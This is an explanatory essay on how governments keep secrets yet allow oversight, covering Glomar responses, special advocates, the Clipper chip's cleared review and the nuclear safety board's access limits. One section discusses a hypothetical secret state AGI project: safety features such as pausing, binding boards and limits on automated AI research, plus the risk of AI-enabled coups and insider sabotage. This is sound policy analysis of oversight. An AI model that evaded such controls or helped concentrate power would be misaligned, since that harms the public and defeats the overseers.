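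American agencies likewise bear the burden of justifying the reply, as the appeals court in Washington noted in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA*. They lose the right to give it once they have officially acknowledged the fact they are refusing to confirm. In 2013 the same court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records about drone strikes, because the president, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA director had all discussed the strikes in public. *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), by the privacy group EPIC, contrasted this ruling with EPIC's own suit over the NSA's reported partnership with Google. News reports of that partnership were widespread but not official, so the NSA could still refuse to confirm or deny.

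The exception for officially acknowledged information is narrow. James Connell, a lawyer for a Guantánamo detainee, asked the CIA for records about its "operational control" over detainees there, which a published summary of a Senate Intelligence Committee report had mentioned. The CIA acknowledged a few documents that were already public and would neither confirm nor deny having more. The court ruled against Connell, according to the Justice Department's *Connell v. CIA* (2024). It held that the Senate summary didn't count as official acknowledgement because a congressional committee had written it, even though the CIA had commented on it and helped decide what could be published.

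Connell's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Their petition, the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), said that the federal appeals court in New York let judges weigh any relevant evidence that records existed, not just the agency's own statements. The Supreme Court declined the case on June 30, 2025. The ACLU of D.C.'s case page, *Connell v. CIA*, says that a Glomar response "completely defeats" a request because the agency never has to explain why the contents of any record should stay secret.

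The Washington court's rule is easy to apply, but it lets the agency decide when it must stop refusing to confirm or deny. One of the court's judges, Douglas Ginsberg, fairly defended the rule by noting that further disclosures can still do harm when some of the facts are public. But a foreign intelligence service would have taken the Senate summary seriously, because the committee had read the CIA's files and the CIA had checked the text. A judge assessing what an adversary would learn from official confirmation should be allowed to consider how credible the summary already was.

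Since 1986, American law has allowed agencies, in a few law enforcement cases, to treat certain records as outside the Freedom of Information Act and reply that they have none. This hides the secret better than a refusal does, but it is worse because it makes every honest "no records" reply a little harder to believe.

### Substitutes and special advocates

In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets judges approve unclassified summaries of secret evidence and lets prosecutors offer a statement admitting the facts that the evidence would tend to prove. Either substitute must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. A witness might describe "a government facility in the region" without naming the CIA station or confirming that there was one. If no substitute meets that standard, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure, but the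 judge may then dismiss the charges.

That happened in the case of Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica. Prosecutors charged him with lying to investigators about the secret supply of weapons to Nicaraguan rebels. He said he needed to discuss CIA stations and projects in Central America to defend himself. The judge found the government's substitutes inadequate, the attorney general refused to release the information, and the case ended in November 1989. Lawrence Walsh, the independent prosecutor who had brought it, objected that much of the information was already public.

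The threat of dismissal makes officials decide how much a secret is worth to them. The method's weakness is that officials write the first draft of the summary, and the defence may not be allowed to see the original, so its lawyers may not know about omissions they would object to.

British courts sometimes use a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who represents someone shut out of a closed hearing. The advocate reads the secret evidence, questions the government's witnesses and argues that more of the material should be disclosed. Parliament introduced the system in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and in 2013 extended closed hearings to most civil claims.

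The case of a Libyan man known as M shows what a special advocate can achieve. The government had held him without trial since November 2002 as a suspected terrorist. In March 2004 the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which had heard both open and secret evidence, found no reasonable grounds for the suspicion, and he went free. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Its judges called the procedure less than ideal but thought that special advocates could obtain justice for detainees.

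Special advocates have the job of looking for mistakes in the government's case, which gives a check that a judge reading alone cannot. But once they have read the secret evidence, they can't discuss the case with the person they represent unless the court permits it. For example, the evidence may say that a man met a bomb-maker in Leeds on a day when he was actually in hospital, but his advocate can't ask him where he was. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that governments must tell detainees enough about the allegations for them to give their advocates useful instructions.

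### Publishing the rules

A government can also publish the rules for an activity while keeping its operations secret. In 2015 the US Justice Department published its policy on cell-site simulators, devices that British police bodies would not discuss. The policy generally required federal agents to get a warrant and set deadlines for deleting the data they collected. The public could debate whether those rules were strict enough without learning which suspects the agents were tracking.

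This only works if the published rule means what it appears to mean. A section of the Patriot Act let the FBI demand records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In secret rulings, the court that supervises surveillance accepted that this could cover records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, and the NSA collected them in bulk. Hardly anyone outside the government would have guessed from the public statute that officials thought it allowed this.

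Senator Ron Wyden knew from his seat on the Senate Intelligence Committee that the NSA was collecting data on millions of Americans, but he could not tell the public because the information was classified. At an open hearing on March 12, 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly." Wyden later said that he had sent the question to Clapper's office the day before and had given him a chance to correct his answer afterwards.

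In June the Guardian published one of the secret court orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. Clapper at first called his reply the "least untruthful" one he could have given. He later apologised to the committee and said he had been thinking of a different surveillance law.

Clapper could have said that he would answer in a closed session. But if he had freely denied other rumoured programmes that day, a refusal on this one would have sounded like a yes, as in the 53% example. To protect the programme honestly, he would have needed a habit of refusing all such questions. Clapper's defenders thought Wyden had set a trap by asking in public for an answer he knew was secret, and their complaint has some merit. Wyden could instead have asked whether the government had interpreted any surveillance law in a way that the public could not work out from its text. A yes would have alerted voters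 that something was wrong without revealing to a terrorist that the NSA had his phone records.

Later scrutiny did not support the case for keeping the programme from the public. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, read the classified files. The board reported in January 2014 that it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended it that year.

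### Invented programmes and conditional rules

Overseers can learn a good deal about a secret programme's safeguards by running an exercise based on a fictional programme. The organisers invent a budget, a staff and an accident, and the participants work out who would hear about the accident, who could stop the work and what they would tell the public. In 1983 American military and civilian agencies rehearsed the crash of an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons near Port Gaston, a fictional town they had set up on the Nevada nuclear test site. The agencies could practise together without revealing where the real weapons were.

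The people who write the scenario can, however, make it too easy. They might invent a programme whose managers report every accident within the hour, which wouldn't test what happens if they don't. A scenario that matches a real programme too closely may also reveal it. Outsiders should therefore help to write the scenario, ideally from public information. Even a good exercise shows only that the plans could work, so someone with access still has to check whether the real programme follows them.

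Lawmakers can debate, vote on and publish a conditional rule of the form "any programme that does X must have Y" without knowing whether any programme does X. In 1997, after an inquiry into Cold War radiation experiments, President Clinton issued rules of this kind for secret experiments on people. The rules applied to any classified experiment and did not reveal whether one was under way. They required researchers to obtain the subjects' informed consent and tell them that the project was classified, and they required the board that approved the experiment to include someone from outside the government.

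The wording of the condition can reveal secrets. If a rule mentioned one rare virus and one type of freezer, a reader would assume that the government had both. Legislators can avoid this by covering a broad class of work, including work that nobody is doing. For the same reason, agencies refuse to answer questions even about programmes that don't exist.

The bigger weakness is that the programme's managers often decide whether the condition applies to them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use. Department officials decide which systems need this review, and the deputy defense secretary can waive it for urgent military need. A conditional rule therefore needs a cleared outsider who can look for programmes that should have followed it and didn't.

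### A state project to build AGI

Some people expect the US government to take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Such a project might be highly classified, so it is a good test of whether the public can debate safeguards for a programme that officials may never confirm.

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, called the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. None of these public steps put the leading companies' work under a single government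 project. The existence of a secret project beyond them is a supposition, and official silence is no evidence for it if officials would be equally silent whether or not it existed.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, worked out what such a project would need if it did exist, without taking a position on whether it should. Her proposals drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, so they are informed opinion and nobody has tested them together. She wanted the project's leaders to keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, to stay willing to abandon the race, and to plan from the start for what would follow success. She recommended seven safety features:

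- **Escalating information.** Technical staff would report at regular intervals, at each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Dissenters could have someone else argue their case so that they stayed anonymous.
- **Pausing.** Any technical employee could halt a training run for a short time. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the president could order a halt directly.
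- **A board with binding powers.** Civilian technical experts would approve or block the riskiest steps.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team would check whether the safety work was any good, and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- **Intelligence and crisis planning.** A separate office would track rivals' progress, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate it to justify going faster.
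- **Verification.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty on AI.
- **A plan for automated research.** The project would limit how much authority it gave to AI systems that do AI research, and how far they could speed up the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote these as features of one project. Congress could enact most of them as conditional rules for any federal programme, without saying whether there was one:

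| If any federal programme plans to… | …then it must first |
|---|---|
| Train a model above a set amount of computing power | Give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable |
| Use a new model for its own research | Win the votes of more than a simple majority of the board |
| Connect a model to more systems or data | Make a new safety case and win another such vote |
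| Resume training after a safety pause | Show the board what has changed |

A rule like this would apply equally to a secret laboratory, an openly funded one and one that nobody ever builds. It would reveal little to an adversary, because the risks it covers are already in the public literature. But an outsider would still have to check that a secret laboratory was following it.

The board would do most of that checking. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted Congress to give it legal authority and the same access to data centres, information and staff that contractors working on site have. She contrasted it with the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, whose scientific advisers were not full members. At the leak rate in the earlier invented example, a board of five would add at most 0.05 points to the yearly risk.

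The other checks are less independent. The audit and risk teams would sit inside the project, so they would be outside oversight only if they answered to someone else. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested a special inspector general for the audits, and noted that the Defense Department's existing inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year. Those reports become public within 60 days, minus any parts that would endanger national security. She expected that neither that office nor the Government Accountability Office would have enough technical expertise. The obvious recruits for the board come from a few small research groups, because many of the companies' experts might already be working for the project.

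She also took the security risks seriously, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign governments without state help. The project's data centres would be cut off from outside networks, and its leaders would have a plan ready in case someone stole a model. She acknowledged that an insider could sabotage the project by misusing the power to halt training, and thought that requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour would limit the damage. Treaty verification could take place outside the most secret part of the project, with lower clearances and foreign partners.

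The safety cases are the hardest part of the plan to carry out. Hastings-Woodhouse conceded that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing one for a model much more capable than today's, so following her rules would in effect delay AGI. She thought the project should accept the delay. But leaders who believed China was about to overtake them would want to waive the rules, and in a secret project the public might not find out if they did.

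Other proposals would avoid a single project. Mark and Scher examined a system that would leave AI development with companies but require government approval before they released a model. They also considered classifying dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. Classification would face a serious constitutional obstacle, because the government would be stopping people from publishing their own work. It would probably have to convince a court that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. To do that, its lawyers would have to set out something close to a leak threat model, at least for the judge.

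In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a small group with sole access to very powerful AI could use it to seize control of a country. They recommended sharing those capabilities, and information about how people were using them, among several independent bodies, which conflicts with a strict need-to-know rule. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted the project to plan for an internal coup but left the wider problem of concentrated power out of her paper. A board that ruled only on technical safety might approve a reliable model for people who meant to misuse it.

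Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide and would invite rivals to sabotage it. Hastings-Woodhouse's advice supports the claim that it would be hard to hide. She suggested that the United States track Chinese AI by measuring how much electricity data centres draw from the grid, and Chinese analysts could do the same to American ones. Officials might still have good reason to keep a model's design and weights secret, but they would gain much less by refusing to confirm that the project exists, since a satellite could photograph its power lines.

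## The Clipper chip and the experts allowed to see a secret algorithm

Once officials admit that a secret exists, they can let a few cleared outsiders examine it and report to the public. The Clinton administration tried this in 1993 with Skipjack, a secret cipher (a method of scrambling messages) that it wanted Americans to use on their telephones. Five experts studied Skipjack that summer and found it strong. The government published the cipher in 1998, which allowed others to check the experts' verdict.

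### A telephone chip with a government key

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would scramble calls on an ordinary telephone. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher the government had approved in 1977. Blaze (2011) recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The officials persuaded AT&T to switch to a chip from the NSA, and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices.

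The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) introduced this "Clipper Chip" on April 16. Its central feature was key escrow, which means that someone else holds a copy of the key. A wiretap would work like this:

1. Two telephones agree on a session key, a number that scrambles one call.
2. Each chip locks the session key with a second key, unique to that chip, and sends the result along with its serial number at the start of the call.
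3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap record the call and use a special decoder to read the serial number.
4. Two separate agencies each hold one part of the chip's unique key. They give both parts to the police, who use them to unlock the session key and then the call.

Nobody had to buy the Clipper chip, but the government hoped it would spread. To encourage companies to adopt it, the government let them export Clipper products more easily than other strong encryption.

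### The case for secrecy and the case against

John Podesta, an assistant to President Clinton, gave three reasons in July 1993 for keeping Skipjack classified. A manufacturer who knew the cipher could build telephones that used it without the government's key. Hostile governments and groups could use it to protect their own messages. His third reason was that the NSA classified every cipher it designed for defence systems.

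The last of these reasons is only a habit and doesn't address what a leak would do. The second is stronger, because Skipjack came from a family of ciphers that protected classified data. The first is an unusual secrecy claim, since the secret protected the government's wiretaps rather than the callers. The secret was also unlikely to last, because anyone could buy a chip containing Skipjack. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal computing standards, estimated that the chip would resist specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million for one to four years. A foreign intelligence service could easily afford that, so classification would mostly have stopped ordinary manufacturers.

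Cryptographers have argued since the 19th century that a good cipher should be safe even if the enemy knows how it works. They trust a cipher after many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody outside the government could try to break Skipjack. Some also suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read calls without asking anyone for the keys. On the day of the announcement, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR, 1993) called for the technical data.

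When NIST asked for comments on making the system a federal standard, 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secret cipher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded most of the comments from outside government, and many repeated its points. The numbers therefore reflect its campaign as much as independent expert opinion.

### Five reviewers and five weeks

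The White House had promised on the first day that outside experts would see the cipher and "publicly report their findings". NIST, which was also proposing the standard, chose whom to invite. According to Gomes (1993), in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*, NIST invited 11 people on the condition that they obtain a security clearance and agree to speak publicly without revealing how the cipher worked, and six declined.

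The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. They were well qualified. Tuchman had led the IBM team that designed DES, and Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers. An anonymous commenter asked, in *Re: technical review of the Slipjack algorithm*, whether any of the reviewers knew how to break ciphers. Brickell did, and had won a $1,000 prize for doing so in the 1980s.

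The reviewers' independence was less impressive. Sandia is a government-owned nuclear weapons laboratory. Maher was working on AT&T's Clipper telephone during the review. Denning had argued in print that spring for keeping telephone systems open to lawful wiretaps. None of this shows that they slanted their findings, but the panel had no prominent critic of Clipper who could reassure people who distrusted the chip.

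According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the reviewers first met for three days in June at a classified computing centre in Maryland, where Skipjack's designer explained every feature and the head of the NSA's evaluation team presented its results. Each reviewer then worked on a separate part of the problem as time allowed. They met for another three days in July and reported on July 28, just over five weeks after they had started. Denning ran tests on a Cray supercomputer at the NSA, and NSA staff helped to program and run them. Some of the tests were based on suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who had criticised DES in the 1970s.

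The reviewers first considered brute force, which means trying every possible key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, so there were 2^80 of them, about a trillion trillion.

| Machine | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| One processor of the Cray | More than 400 billion years |
| All eight processors, with heavily optimised software | About a billion years |
| Imagined machine with 100,000 processors, costing about $50 million | About 4 million years |
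| Imagined machine with 1.2 billion special chips, costing $1.2 billion | 1 year |

They also compared Skipjack with DES, which had a 56-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so Skipjack's 24 extra bits made a search take 2^24 (nearly 17 million) times as long. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to that of breaking DES in 1993.

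A shortcut attack, which uses a flaw in the design to avoid trying every key, was harder to rule out. The reviewers checked whether Skipjack's output looked random and whether certain keys were unusually weak. They also tried differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results for clues to the key. They found no weakness. But they acknowledged that a full evaluation would take "many man-years", and said they had concentrated on reviewing how the NSA designed and tested the cipher. Their confidence therefore rested partly on the work of dozens of NSA staff, many of whom had spent at least a year on it.

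The panel found no significant risk of a shortcut attack on Skipjack, or of anyone breaking it by brute force in the next 30 to 40 years. It also concluded that Skipjack had to stay classified to protect law enforcement and national security, but that its strength did not depend on secrecy. The conclusion about strength was a cryptographic finding, and it meant that a leak of the algorithm would not expose anyone's calls. Whether Skipjack had to stay classified was a policy judgement, on which the five cryptographers had no special authority.

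### What Matt Blaze found

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, never saw Skipjack's design. After an NSA team briefed the laboratory, he and a colleague posted a factual summary online. The NSA then invited him to its headquarters and lent him a newer device that contained Skipjack and the same kind of key escrow. He asked to publish his results, and the agency agreed.

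In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, discovered that people could use Clipper's strong encryption and still defeat the feature that gave the police access. The New York Times (1994) reported that this could leave Clipper no more useful to the government than encryption already on the market. Some AT&T executives couldn't understand why an employee would publish a flaw in a system the company was selling, but the managers of Bell Laboratories backed him.

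NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly said that the weakness did not expose anyone's conversations. It added that the technique was too slow for most telephone calls and that criminals had simpler options, such as buying a different device. It also said government researchers had known the access feature could be defeated and had accepted the risk.

That reply defends the chip but weakens the secrecy claim. Four months earlier, NIST had justified classifying Skipjack by saying that secrecy would prevent anyone from making devices that used the cipher without key escrow. Blaze had bypassed key escrow without learning the cipher. If officials already knew this was possible, they had overstated what secrecy achieved.

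The flaw lay outside what the panel had certified. NSA staff had briefed the reviewers on the access feature in June 1993, but parts of the wider system were unfinished, so the reviewers left the feature for a final report. The National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board's *1993 Annual Report* (1994) recorded Denning's statement that they would evaluate the whole system once the details were available. The board, which Congress had created to advise on federal computer security, had urged the government not to extend key escrow beyond its existing plans until people understood the issues.

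The secretary of commerce approved the standard in February 1994 anyway, on NIST's recommendation. When critics complained that they had too little information about the system, NIST replied that independent experts had examined the classified algorithm. Its announcement also cited their finding of no significant risk of a trap door in the cipher. These statements about the algorithm were true, but many critics were asking whether they could trust the whole system. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption product, had warned before the panel reported that there were "a million other places" to intercept a message.

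### What cryptographers found after 1998

The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998, after it had abandoned Clipper. Three years earlier, someone had anonymously posted what looked like the secret cipher on the internet, but the official version showed it was a fake. Nothing suggests that any of the five reviewers leaked the real one.

Within about a week, academic cryptographers Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) had removed three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations (simple steps that combine two pieces of data) and could break the resulting cipher in seconds on a personal computer. They concluded in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* that Skipjack lacked a large margin of safety.

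Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005), an extended version of a 1999 paper, describes an attack on the cipher with one round removed. The attack uses differences between messages that the correct key could never produce, and eliminates every key that produces them. It takes about 2^78 steps, which is only four times faster than trying all 2^80 keys, and requires the encrypted versions of at least 17 billion messages of the attacker's choosing and about two million terabytes of memory. It does not work on the full 32 rounds and was no threat to anyone's telephone calls.

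Researchers taking part in open review made mistakes too. Another group published attacks on up to 28 rounds, and in 2001 a French cryptographer showed that several of them did not work. A claimed attack on the full cipher in 2002 also turned out to be flawed. Other researchers could find these errors because they could examine the same cipher.

The panel's finding on brute force has also held up, although its comparison with DES soon became outdated. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a DES key in 56 hours. At that rate, searching for a Skipjack key would have taken roughly 100,000 years. NIST stopped approving Skipjack for new encryption after 2010 because 80-bit keys were becoming too short, but nobody is known to have broken the full cipher.

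The reviewers were right about the question they answered, but their finding of "no significant risk" gave the public no idea how close the cipher came to failing. Academics began to work that out within days. The panel can't be blamed for missing the 31-round attack, which required developing a new technique.

### The terms of a cleared review

The rules for choosing reviewers excluded some of the best candidates. Skipjack's classification barred foreign nationals from seeing it, so Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who had introduced differential cryptanalysis to public research, could not have joined a panel that was testing for that attack. A government may have good reason for such a rule, but it could still let critics nominate some of the cleared reviewers. It could also publish the reasons people give for declining. Nobody can tell whether the six who refused in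 1993 were busy, objected to the conditions or distrusted the review.

The review's scope mattered most in this case. Officials offered a review of the algorithm, but the public was worried about the chip, the keys and the people holding them. The reviewers tried to widen their work, but they had no power to delay the standard until they had finished. A sponsor that wants credit for a review should agree in advance not to approve the system before the reviewers have examined all of it.

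The short review also limits how much a favourable verdict shows. Five people working part-time for five weeks might find a serious flaw, but if they find nothing, there may still be a flaw that takes longer to find. Congress gave a broader study of encryption policy two years and $800,000, according to NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994), but the administration went ahead with Clipper without waiting for it. The National Research Council finished that study in 1996. Of the committee's 16 members, 13 had received secret briefings, and those 13 concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information.

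The panel could publish its conclusions, which made its review much more useful than a private briefing, but readers could not repeat its tests until 1998. Blaze had less access, but he could describe his whole experiment because he had learned no secrets, and anyone with the same device could check it. Outside evaluators who test an AI model without seeing its weights are in a similar position. A programme that fears a leak can have cleared reviewers read the design and uncleared ones attack the finished product.

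Reviewers also need a way to disagree in public. NIST asked the five for individual findings, but at their first meeting they agreed to combine them into one report. That report contains no dissent, perhaps because there was none, but readers can't tell whether all five were equally confident or whether someone conceded a point during drafting. A signed paragraph from each reviewer on each conclusion would have settled this without revealing anything about the cipher.

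Even a panel with all these terms would have judged Skipjack only as it stood in July 1993. Only a standing inspectorate could have checked later changes to the chips and whether the agencies holding the keys followed their own rules.

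## The nuclear safety board and the 2018 limits on its access

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988 as a standing inspectorate for the country's nuclear weapons plants. The Board stations engineers with security clearances inside the plants, and it doesn't answer to the Department of Energy, which owns them. The department cut back the Board's access in 2018 and again in 2026, both times for reasons that had little to do with leaks.

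### Inspectors who advise but cannot order

For decades the Department of Energy and its predecessors ran the weapons plants and also decided whether they were safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power reactors, had no authority over most of them. Plutonium caught fire at the Rocky Flats plant near Denver in 1957 and again in 1969, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 drew attention to the department's ageing reactors. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a department presentation, traces the Board's creation to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public.

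Congress left the secretary of energy in charge of both running and regulating the plants, and made the Board an adviser. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), the Board oversaw more than 150 facilities at ten sites. It had about 90 staff in fiscal 2019, roughly 65 of them in its technical office. Ten resident inspectors worked at five sites, including Los Alamos and Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons.

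The original statute required the secretary to give the Board ready access to whatever facilities, people and information "the Board considers necessary". Congress thus let the inspectors, rather than the department, judge their own need to know, though the secretary could still refuse anyone who lacked the right clearance or didn't need the information for their duties.

The Board cannot fine anyone or shut a plant. It can send the secretary a formal recommendation, which the secretary must accept or reject in writing, publishing the reasons and reporting to Congress. If the secretary accepts it, the department must write a plan for carrying it out. The Board can also make binding demands for reports. A July report to Congress by Board member Patricia Lee (2026) describes a case in which the Board used both powers. The department had rejected a 2019 recommendation about the Savannah River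 plants that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The Board then required a yearly report on what the department was doing to protect nearby workers.

Much of this happens in public. The Board posts its recommendations, its correspondence with the department, and the resident inspectors' weekly reports on its website, DNFSB. These documents can cover a hazard without describing a weapon. In an earlier report, from January, Lee (2026) discussed the controls meant to prevent an explosion of radioactive waste at Hanford after an earthquake, and fire protection in an underground laboratory for weapons experiments in Nevada. A foreign bomb designer would learn almost nothing from either discussion, but a saboteur might learn more, which is a fair reason to leave some details out of the published version.

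### The Drell panel

Congress excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's remit, but let the Board see the weapons information it needed for its work at the plants. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with security clearances to examine the weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford, a longtime government adviser, chaired the panel. The other members were Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Foster's career made him less of an outsider, but the panel reported to Congress rather than to the warheads' designers.

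The panel's public report, issued that December, concluded that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than their designers had believed. Three-dimensional computer models, which the laboratories had only recently been able to run, had revealed weaknesses that simpler calculations missed. The panel worried that a fuel fire might reach a short-range missile carried by bombers standing ready on runways. It also criticised the Trident II submarine missile, because the Navy had arranged the warheads around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate and had chosen a warhead explosive that was easier to set off by accident than the available alternative.

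Some of the dangerous weapons were soon taken off alert or withdrawn, but the panel deserves only part of the credit. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had taken the short-range missile off the alert bombers in June 1990, six months before the panel reported, after the heads of the weapons laboratories warned of the danger. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off alert and ordered the withdrawal of nuclear artillery shells, one type of which had also worried the laboratories. The end of the Cold War made both decisions much easier. The Trident warhead kept its more sensitive explosive, and the government installed new explosive of the same kind when it refurbished the warhead three decades later.

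The panel showed that outsiders could study the country's most closely guarded designs and publish a useful warning without revealing the designs. But its members' role ended with their review, as the Skipjack reviewers' had, and they had no continuing right to check what the Navy did next.

### What Order 140.1 put out of reach

From 2001, a department manual required staff to cooperate fully with the Board. On May 14, 2018, the department replaced it with Order 140.1, which it had written without the Board's help. The Board had received a draft less than three weeks earlier. The new order dropped the words "as the Board considers necessary" and provided for access only "as necessary", so the department, rather than the Board, now decided what the Board needed.

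It also set specific limits, and the department defended them on different grounds.

| What the order restricted | The department's ground | Kind of ground |
|---|---|---|
| People without the right clearance, or without a need for the information in their duties | The statute already allowed this | Secrecy |
| Facilities where an accident would have only local effects | The Board protects the public, and such an accident would reach only workers | Authority |
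| Information with no "reasonable relationship" to the Board's functions | The Board should keep to its legal role | Authority |
| Unapproved drafts, and the meetings that produced them | Staff need to speak freely before a decision | Deliberation |
| Records covered by the Privacy Act | Handing them over would break that law | Privacy |

Only the first row is a secrecy claim, and it added nothing to existing law. In the documents GAO collected on why the department wanted a new order, officials cited blurred roles, outdated rules and expense, but no leak by anyone at the Board.

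Cost was a motive for the 2018 limits. In 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the department had let the Board become the de facto regulator of work unrelated to weapons. Two years earlier, an outside commission had found that laboratories sometimes mistook the Board's passing observations for formal recommendations. The deputy secretary approved a "realignment" to make the laboratories more efficient and cut costs. The complaint had some substance, and the old manual had credited the Board with a power to reject the department's plans that the statute does not contain. But the laboratories' trouble came from how the department reacted to advice. The department could have told the laboratories to stop applying the Board's advice to unrelated work without limiting the Board's access.

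The argument about authority depended on the word "public", which the statute did not define and the order defined as people beyond the site boundary. In slides for its staff, the Department of Energy argued that the lower-hazard facilities posed only "significant localized risks" and were therefore exempt. This reading conflicted with the department's past practice. Since 1990 the Board had made at least seven recommendations about worker safety, and the department had accepted all of them without disputing the Board's authority. A department lawyer did object in 2012, but GAO found that the department had never given a reasoned explanation for changing course in 2018. As for privacy, the Privacy Act was already 14 years old when Congress wrote the Board's statute, and Congress made no exception for it.

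### The closed meetings at Pantex

The department's most reasonable ground for limiting access was the need to protect deliberation. At Pantex, groups of experts examine each operation on a nuclear explosive for gaps in the safety measures. They hear briefings, watch demonstrations and then discuss their findings. The Board's staff had observed these meetings since the 1990s, but in 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons programme, barred them from the discussions. Its administrator argued that the experts had to be able to talk openly, and pointed out that NNSA's own senior leaders stayed away for the same reason. The Air Force had made a similar argument about crash witnesses in *Reynolds*.

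The administrator's letter, as GAO summarised it, gave no example of an expert holding back in front of the Board's staff. People do sometimes hold back in front of an inspector, but the staff had been in the room for about 25 years, long enough for NNSA to have noticed it happening. The Board replied that it could not analyse anything independently if it heard only someone else's account.

NNSA's proposed compromise also rules out secrecy as the reason for excluding the Board's staff from the discussions. The agency offered to brief them after each discussion, and they would have learned many of the same secrets about nuclear explosives from the briefing. NNSA evidently trusted the staff to keep those secrets, but it objected to their presence while the experts disagreed.

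### The Board's objections and Congress's answer

In September 2018, Hamilton, the Board's acting chairman, wrote to Energy Secretary Rick Perry with the approval of all four members. He objected to the exemption of facilities, the narrow definition of "public", the omission of wording about who decides, and the limits on drafts and meetings. He argued that advice on a new building is most useful early in the design, when every document is still a draft (Hamilton, 2018).

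DNFSB (2018) reported a staff estimate, one side's worst case, that the order could leave the Board overseeing only 29% of the department's defence nuclear facilities. But Hamilton told a House committee in April 2019 that he saw little direct risk to the Board's access, because department orders did not bind the Board. He was more worried that the Board would have to subpoena what it had once got by asking, which would slow it down. He also feared that it would no longer be able to monitor the department's precautions against accidental chain reactions, a danger Los Alamos physicists had found at Oak Ridge during the war.

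The order's effects varied between sites. Leone (2019), in *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*, reported that the Board's staff had been turned away from meetings twice in a row at one unnamed site. Contractors at three sites told GAO they weren't sure whether they could talk to the Board's staff without a federal official present. In January 2020, some 20 months after the order took effect, one contractor's representative at Hanford had only recently heard of it.

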